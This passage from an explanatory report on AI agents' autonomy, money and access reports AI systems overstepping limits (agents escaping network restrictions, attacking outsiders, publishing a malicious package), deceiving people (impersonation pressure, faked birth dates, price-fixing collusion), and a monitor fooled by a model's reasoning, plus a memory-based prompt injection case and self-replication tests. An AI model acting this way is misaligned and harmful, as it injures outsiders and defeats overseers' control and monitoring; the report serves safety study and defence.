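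- METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

The smooth growth is fair evidence that something besides new models lengthened the turns, such as trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements. It is weaker evidence of how much more freedom the models could handle. Better models alone could explain the staff figures. As Anthropic points out, METR's five hours is the time the work takes a person, not the agent's running time. METR's threshold is also a 50% success rate, so a user who can't accept failure half the time has good reason to check sooner.

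Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Most of the data on autonomy comes from programming, where users can run tests to find mistakes.

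Even so, if Anthropic is right about the overhang, some of the power of current models is waiting on users' habits and settings.

### What always-on agents have done

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual tool calls from its customers' systems, where agents already run on a schedule. One group of calls consisted of routine system checks during heartbeats. Claude scored these calls 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Much always-on work is probably similarly routine.

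OpenClaw, one such agent used by individuals, came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using it. A language model labelled what each user cared about and whether they got what they wanted. Users got what they wanted in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, 34.7% of posts about the resources it consumed and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk.

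The low figures don't measure how often OpenClaw goes wrong, since people rarely write about risk when nothing has happened. The subjects of users' concerns are more informative. What a run cost, what the agent could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask permission all came up more often in these concerns than in posts overall, while the underlying model did not.

*Agents of Chaos* shows how such costs can build up unnoticed. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, but nobody told either agent when to stop. They continued for at least nine days, designed a protocol for working together, and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small amount compared with Vats and Golev's test, where OpenCode used almost twenty times as many tokens for each task it solved. Flux also set up a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

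Strangers could also make agents use more and more memory. A researcher who owned neither of the agents Doug and Mira asked both to remember every conversation, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB, which overloaded the email server. The agents didn't tell their owner about the growing burden.

These cases show what can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the software was new, and people started most of the agents' actions.

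AI Digest's AI Village project gave its agents more constructive goals. *My pitch for the AI Village* describes the original setup, in which four agents, each with its own computer, shared a group chat and a long-term goal and ran for hours every weekday. AI Digest's *Village blog* reports that the agents raised $2,000 for charity in the first season and later organised an event that brought 23 people to a park. These results are modest for months of work, but to achieve them the agents had to persuade people outside the project to donate or attend.

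### Contacts and reputation

An agent that runs for months can build up money, accounts with a history, and contacts who answer its messages. A year into AI Village, one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used its own account on a forum for bots to raise money for Doctors Without Borders. It could point readers to the project's public record, which a new agent with the same weights would not have.

People still supply much of this standing. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks with no assigned tasks. The researchers did not interfere with the agents' daily behaviour, but they repaired failures and created the agents' accounts, because an agent couldn't obtain an identity or a wallet by itself. Shapira and colleagues also had to help Ash register for email, but Ash then handled routine messages alone and built up a list of contacts.

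That list made a later deception more damaging. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, invented an emergency in which a named man was trying to hurt people, and told Ash to spread the news. Ash emailed everyone on its list, and within minutes worried recipients were asking about it. A new agent with no contacts could have written the same email but would have had few people to send it to.

Agents can also damage their own reputations or lose them unfairly. In December 2025, AI Village agents sent strangers unsolicited thank-you emails. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced one from GPT-5.2 to The Carpentries, a group that teaches research computing. In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. After Ash posted about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent put Ash on a public list of offenders for stealing credentials, which Ash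 had not done.

### Stored errors and planted instructions

If an agent saves a mistake to a memory file, the mistake can outlast the conversation and recur whenever the scaffold loads that file. If the refund agent wrongly noted that the shop always refunds damaged items in full, it might overpay every later customer who should get a partial refund, without exceeding the $50 limit.

An attacker can use memory in the same way. One researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a website where the researcher could edit it at any time. The researcher added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and when the researcher reminded it of the date, it sent Flux a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list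 of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server when asked. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to.

More direct attacks failed in the same study. An agent refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and dismissed fake administrator commands. The researchers didn't compare the methods under equal conditions, but the constitution had an obvious advantage because Ash had helped to write it and had itself stored the link.

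An ordinary prompt injection has to reach the agent again in each new session. Ash's memory file contained a link to a web page, so the attacker could change Ash's instructions by editing that page, without access to Ash's machine or credentials. The link would have stayed in the file even if the model had been replaced, and the next model could have read it.

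## Money: wallets, purchases and the reinvestment of earnings

Somebody has to pay for an agent's model, servers and any outside services for as long as it runs, and so far that has nearly always been the agent's owner. An agent that earned more than it cost could cover its own costs, and the surplus could pay for more agents.

An agent can exchange money for other affordances, such as computing power, subscriptions, advertising and human labour for physical tasks. Most other affordances do one job. The shop's refund tool only pays refunds, and a key to a company's wiki only lets an agent edit the wiki. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, money mostly adds to an agent's reachable capability, because an agent with $1,000 and a browser can get anything that somebody will sell it for that amount.

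An agent still needs a seller willing to deal with it, and the market for some things is thin. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for jobs there and earned nothing. That is one person's experience in the site's first weeks, but it suggests that few agents had both money and a use for human labor.

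### Four ways for an agent to pay

The simplest method is to let the agent shop in a browser where the user is already logged in. The shop then charges the card it has on file.

A company card gives the agent more choice, because the number works at any business that accepts cards, up to the card's limit. Philips (2026), an engineer at the US company Lead Bank, warns that developers tend to copy reusable credentials like card numbers into scripts and use them again in other projects. An agent that keeps retrying a failed purchase can also run up charges that look like fraud. Banks' fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases too, because they treat fast, automated patterns as suspicious.

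A *delegated payment mandate* lets an agent make only a particular purchase that the user has authorised in advance, for example printer paper from one supplier, for at most $60, before Friday. A payment service checks what the agent tries to buy against the mandate and releases the money only if the two match.

The fourth method is a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who can sign with the wallet's secret key can spend the money, so an agent that holds the key has much the same problem as one with a card number in a script. Philips prefers a wallet service that keeps the key away from the agent. The service checks each payment against the owner's limits on amount, seller and timing, then approves it, refuses it or asks for further approval.

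| Method | What the agent has | Who can stop a payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer login | A logged-in browser session | The user, the shop or the card's bank | The shop, with a refund, or the bank, after a dispute |
| Company card | A card number | The company or its bank | The seller or the bank, in the same way |
| Delegated mandate | A limited authorisation | The user, by revoking it, or the service that checks it | Depends on whether a card, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency carries the money |
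| Cryptocurrency wallet | A key, or access to a service that signs | Whoever controls the key, before signing | Normally only the recipient, by sending the money back |

Cryptocurrency suits very small automatic purchases, and x402 is an early standard for them. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that web servers have long been able to send but rarely used. Suppose the online shop's agent needs one delivery record from a data company that charges a cent for it:

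1. The agent's scaffold requests the record.
2. The data company's server replies with code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The shop's wallet checks the request against its limits and signs an authorisation for one cent to that address. No money has moved yet.
4. The scaffold repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The data company, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The payment settles when the network adds the transfer to the ledger.
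6. The server sends the record and a receipt.

The shop can easily stop this payment at step 3 by not letting the wallet sign. After step 5, it can't get the cent back unless the data company returns it, even if the record turns out to be wrong. The company that issues a digital currency can sometimes freeze a holder's money, but that doesn't return the money to the shop. As with the $40 refund, a retry is safe only if it reuses the original authorisation, which works just once.

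Stein counted 46 MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026, concentrated in cryptocurrency. That is about a 26-fold increase, but public MCP tools of all kinds increased about 35-fold over roughly the same year, so payment servers don't seem to have grown faster than MCP tools overall. The count covers only published software and doesn't measure how much money agents spend.

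### Project Vend and Vending-Bench

A model can spend money as soon as it has a payment credential, but it needs customers to earn any. The longest-running public test of this began in 2025 with a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the fridge as a shop for about a month. The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly posed as its wholesaler.

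Claudius lost money, often through basic business mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it brought discounts back within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on missing scaffolding and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

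The second phase was an imperfect test of that diagnosis because Anthropic upgraded the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, ran the shop with a customer database, a browser and a display of what each item had cost. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either.

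A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive agent ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots.

People still did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had no way to pay suppliers without them. They also caught legal mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, and Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's profits account for the cost of running the models or the time of the people who helped, so it is hard to tell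 whether the shop could have supported itself.

Customers who want the shop to fail can still ruin it. In December 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a similar kiosk with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The office shop has friendlier customers and has apparently kept improving. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company runs the machine.

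Andon Labs also publishes scores for a simulated version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

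In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, a gain of about $41 a day. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices. GPT-5.1, a weaker model, paid $2.40 a can for soda and once paid a supplier that had already closed.

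### Shops and websites with real money

Real businesses have been harder to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop had $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs had paid Anthropic about the same amount for the model.

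Luna made some plain mistakes, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25 and failing to schedule anyone for opening day. It also lost track of its attendance policy, so an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts kept the job for months, until Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory. But better management alone wouldn't have saved the shop. Rent and the model together cost about $11,500 a month, while sales brought in about $4,000, so sales would have had to nearly triple just to cover those two expenses, before any stock or wages.

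An AI-run café in Stockholm has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in.

Websites avoid the rent. In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and the rules allowed no human help. The agents chose what to sell, but it had to be something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

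| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and read a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude sold much more but spent heavily to do it. Its business printing same-day funeral programmes took in $338 and lost $503, the largest loss among the 15 businesses the benchmark lists. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

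Three days is a very short time for a new business, and part of the spending went on setup. Claude was also closer to breaking even than the table suggests. Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same ads and average sale, Claude's revenue would have risen from about $140 to $328 per business, against spending of about $342. This excludes the cost of the model itself and any extra cost of serving more customers.

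### When earnings can pay for growth

Suppose that one *instance*, meaning a running copy of an agent with its own accounts, earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day. Setting up a new instance costs K. If there are N instances and all of the surplus goes into new ones, the surplus of N(e − c) pays for N(e − c)/K new instances a day. As a fraction of N,

growth per day = (e − c)/K

Take some invented figures: e = $12, c = $10 and K = $100. Each instance earns enough in 50 days to pay for another, so numbers grow by 2% a day and double in about 35 days. If e is only $9, the formula gives −1% a day, and the numbers shrink. (That exact rate assumes that closing an instance recovers its $100. If closing one recovers nothing, the instances use up whatever savings they have and then stop.)

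With a margin this thin, an 8% fall in earnings, from $12 to $11, halves the growth rate and lengthens the doubling time to about 70 days. A fall to $10 stops growth.

Instances also close for other reasons, such as a suspended account or a fine. If a share d of them closes each day, growth falls to (e − c)/K − d. In the example, losing one instance in 50 each day cancels all growth, because the average instance then lasts just long enough to pay for its replacement.

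By this measure, no trial with real money has yet shown a clear surplus. Claude's websites each took in about $44 a day and spent about $107, although some of that spending was set-up cost and belongs in K. Luna's shop lost money every month on average. The later Project Vend shops may have had a positive e − c, but only with help from people that wasn't counted as a cost. Vending-Bench 2 does show a clear surplus, but each agent manages only one machine, so it has nowhere to reinvest its earnings.

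An owner can slow growth by reinvesting only part of the surplus. Reinvesting half would cut growth in the example to 1% a day, but the number of instances would still keep doubling at a steady rate. A fixed daily limit in dollars keeps growth from accelerating. Suppose that ten instances have a combined surplus of $20 a day and the owner allows no more than $20 a day to be spent on new instances. That pays for one new instance every five days, however many there already are. After 350 days there would be 80 instances, compared with more than 10,000 without the limit.

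To make growth linear, the limit has to apply to the whole group. If each instance's wallet has its own limit of $2 a day, every new instance raises the group's total limit by $2 a day, and growth is as fast as before. A spending cap on each agent is still easy to set and protects the owner from one agent's mistakes.

### Competition, identity checks and the need for an owner

Competition mainly lowers e. Ten agents selling funeral programmes share the customers that one agent had, and they bid against each other for the same advertisements, which also raises c. If each new instance in the example lowered every instance's daily earnings by one cent, growth would slow steadily and stop at 200 instances, when earnings had fallen to $10. A group that grows by copying one successful business is especially exposed to this, since every copy competes with the others.

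Agents may try to avoid competing. In one version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 4.6 was more successful in an earlier test that Futurism describes. It organised a price-fixing agreement that raised bottled water to $3, and it directed competitors to expensive suppliers. Price-fixing raises the colluders' earnings (e) and the supplier tactic raises rivals' costs (c), at least until someone breaks the agreement or a regulator notices.

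Cheaper models lower c, but an owner probably wouldn't keep the whole saving. If c in the example fell from $10 to $1, in line with the yearly price drop that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, and nothing else changed, numbers would double in under a week. But every competitor would get the same cheaper model, so prices would probably fall too. Customers could also use the model themselves instead of paying the business, which is presumably why Andon Labs ruled out anything that a chatbot could provide.

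Identity checks raise K, and sometimes they limit growth in a way that money can't fix. During the trial of 15 businesses, Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude refused to give a false date. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it also made 21 requests for human help. If each new instance needs ten minutes of a person's time for such forms, the number of new instances depends on how many people are available, and growth becomes linear, as it does under a fixed cap. Honest agents face a higher K here than dishonest ones, but a dishonest agent may face a higher d later, when a website discovers the false date and closes the account.

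Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts in that trial, so the agents skipped what is probably the hardest check. An agent can also avoid it by using a cryptocurrency wallet, because anyone can generate a key without showing a passport. Philips wants providers of agents' wallets to match each one to a verified legal entity. Philips also describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for an identity record that an agent can carry between services, so that a seller can trace the agent's actions to a responsible operator. Neither measure would stop an agent from creating an unverified wallet, but the agent would have fewer places to spend the money if sellers insisted on verification.

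A business also needs a legally recognised owner to sign the lease, hold the permits and employ the staff. Luna interviewed about 20 people and chose whom to hire, but News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) explains that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and owns the shop through a subsidiary. Andon Labs also signed the lease, and Petersson's account in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. All of this adds to K and c. More importantly, any surplus belongs to Andon Labs, which can take it out of the business instead of letting Luna spend it. That would bring growth to zero however large e − c became.

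The owner can also speed up growth. The formula describes growth funded by a business's own earnings, but a company with investors doesn't have to wait for those. Andon Labs has kept Luna's shop open at a loss to learn from it, and a richer company could open a hundred such shops before any of them made a profit.

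## Whether withheld access stays withheld

Andon Labs can stop Luna's shop from expanding by keeping the shop's surplus, and Crane could have prevented the PocketOS deletion by keeping one token off one machine. Both remedies work only while access stays withheld. If a capable model ends up with broad access anyway, limits on deployment only delay its power, and the model's weights matter more than the earlier examples suggest.

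People might grant an AI agent access they had withheld because the agent is more useful with it, or the agent might obtain the access without their help. Anthropic noted signs of both in an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. People used the model more autonomously than any earlier model, and its skill at programming and security made it better at working around restrictions.

### Tools, oracles and the pressure to build agents

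People argued about the first possibility long before language models could call tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for assuming that a superhuman AI would act on its own. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* compares agents with *tools*. Both use the available data to work out which action would best serve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and lets them decide. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky pointed out that nearly all software worked like this, and saw no reason why a far more intelligent system couldn't.

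Karnofsky was right that a tool in this sense was possible. A language model without a scaffold is one, and the first version of ChatGPT, in 2022, could only write answers. But the two designs differ only in the last step, and a scaffold like the refund agent's is enough to add that step.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discusses *oracles*, which only answer questions. An oracle is easier to confine than an agent, and its operators can stick to questions whose answers they can check. However, it gives a lot of power to whoever asks the questions, and its answers could mislead them. Bostrom also doubted that tools were as safe as they looked. A tool that runs a powerful search for a solution might return a plan that meets the user's criterion in a way nobody wanted. The software might also need to plan the search itself, and that plan could begin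 with acquiring more resources. In September 2026, an OpenAI model whose only task was to find a fact did something similar on a small scale.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler expected very capable AI to arrive as a collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One might translate, another might design chips, and another might develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single superhuman agent could, so nobody would need to build one. Today's market looks partly like this, with bounded services such as the refund agent. But many of these services run on a few general models, and in Stein's data general-purpose tools made up half of all downloads. Companies now usually make a bounded service by restricting a general model, so someone can remove the bounds by changing the settings.

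Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. An agent is faster and cheaper because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to keep computing. Of the four writers, Gwern came closest to predicting what has happened. Tools that act came to make up most of the downloads in Stein's data, and users of Claude Code gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Voyager, which improved by running its own programs, illustrates the second reason.

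Still, owners can resist this pressure if they accept the drawbacks. OpenAI says it secured its research environments in 2026 despite great cost and delays to its research. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify broader access, but it hasn't said what would count as better.

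### RepliBench and its successors

The second possibility, that a system obtains access itself, is a matter of reachable capability. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of an extreme case, in which an agent copies itself to other machines and keeps running there. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), in *RepliBench*, divided this into four abilities:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
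- copying the model's weights off the machine that holds them
- setting up a working copy on new hardware
- keeping that copy running for a long time

RepliBench (2025) tested five models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, that cover skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating at the time, but were improving quickly.

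Allowing ten attempts makes the scores look high. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. On a real network, the failures might alert somebody. The test also scored the abilities separately, while an agent would need all of them in one run to replicate.

AISI has since published narrower tests. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April, the institute reported an experiment with an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent gained only information, but knowing where it is helps an agent work out what else it could reach.

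### The institute's test in July 2026

A few months later, an AISI test affected people outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine and had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download software. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed such an instruction. It had no monitoring designed to catch out-of-scope actions during a run.

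Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no resulting harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

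The agents tried to use the internet access they already had to obtain things the institute had never offered them, such as other people's approval and access to other people's computers. None of them broke out of its virtual machine. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them, so what one run had obtained was available to later runs.

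Some of the runs had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. The exercise was as bounded as one of Drexler's services, with one goal on one small network, but that didn't limit how the agents pursued the goal.

AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

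### Other failures that summer

Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people lump together incidents with different causes. Sorting these incidents by the access each developer meant to give shows which ones involve a model getting past a restriction.

| Incident | Internet access | What the models did |
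|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Tried to deceive outsiders and get them to run malicious code |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | Entered outside systems |
| OpenAI, July | Closed | Exploited flaws to get online, then entered outside systems |
| OpenAI, September | Closed, with an unnoticed gap | Found the gap and questioned an outside chatbot |

Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from an outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic (2026) is most concerned about a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library where most Python programmers get their software. To open an account, the model looked for money to buy a phone number, found none, and then registered without paying. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and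 credentials from one of them let the model into a security company's database. The model started with only an internet connection and used what it obtained at each step to get further access.

OpenAI reported that in its July incident, several models with reduced safeguards communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access they had not been given. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

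### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use online tools. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely restart. On 20 September, an agent got online again, this time during training.

The model's task was to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to run) relied on two assumptions: the model would be unable to reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

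When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. When it didn't find the answer, it tested its network connection. The system blocked its first direct request, but the agent found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot one test question and 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Staff received an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and they ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

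The worst thing the agent did was ask a chatbot for help. OpenAI still paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because the assumption about the internet had turned out to be false. IANS adds that OpenAI abandoned training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

OpenAI added a second layer of network blocking and restricted web requests to approved sites. It also used teams of agents, running on its best models for cybersecurity, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says these agents found hidden channels between agents and ways out of virtual machines, but no internet route they could easily use without its monitors detecting it. Training resumed on 1 October.

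The stored web is now the only web that these models see in training, but their environments still have some links to the outside. OpenAI kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

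### Skill, disposition and initial access

To cause any of these incidents, a model needed an opening, the skill to use it and a disposition to try. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. OpenAI's September agent made a direct request, which failed. Without the gap, it would have had to find another way out or give up.

Models given the same opportunity behaved very differently. In the institute's exercise, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Those rates are rough, partly because some agents reused what others had left behind. Anthropic later made a cleaner comparison by replaying the incident from a fixed point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari,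 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays measured whether a model started the attack, not whether it succeeded, so the gap probably reflects disposition more than skill.

Information that restrains one model may not restrain another. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the institute edited the task summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's incidents, was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

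These cases show that the weights affect how much access a system ends up with, so the bank's restriction on its strong model may remove less power than the bank expects. Power still depended on access, because the same weights on an isolated machine would have harmed no outsider.

### Why a boundary may hold for one model and fail for the next

When a better model gets past a boundary that held against earlier models, it exploits existing flaws that the earlier models couldn't find or didn't look for. A successful test therefore shows only that the boundary held against the models tested. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

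Suppose that a model tries to get out in one run in 1,000 and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. It then gets out about once in 100,000 runs, and a developer could easily never see it happen. If a stronger model tries just as often but succeeds half the time, it gets out once in 2,000 runs. To bring the risk back to its old level, the stronger model would have to try fifty times less often. (The numbers are invented, and a real developer would know neither of them well.)

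Limits that rely on judgement can also fail when a model's reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident, because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A model that argues more convincingly may also be better at getting past such a monitor, even if it isn't trying to.

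Defenders can use stronger models too, as OpenAI did. They can spend weeks finding and repairing flaws, which gives them an advantage over an agent that has to find one during a training run while monitors are watching. But the agent needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass its security, and that the company expects future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

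### Newer models with the same access

A more skilled model can still be safer with the same access if its training makes it less willing to cause harm. Anthropic built a simulated version of the package incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

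A fall from 80% to 30% is less than threefold, so in the invented example it would offset only a small part of the gain in skill. The fall may also overstate the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what these models would do on a real network.

Newer models don't always behave better. AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

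Good behaviour in a single run is also weak evidence. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into outside accounts and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

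## Limiting what an agent can reach

A model that behaves well in one run may attack in the next, so security engineers often prefer limits that don't depend on its behaviour. An agent without a payment key can't make a payment, whatever its model outputs, unless it finds a key elsewhere. These limits rule out an action in advance instead of checking each attempt. They also rule out some useful work, and researchers have measured how much for a few of them.

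### Least privilege and object capabilities

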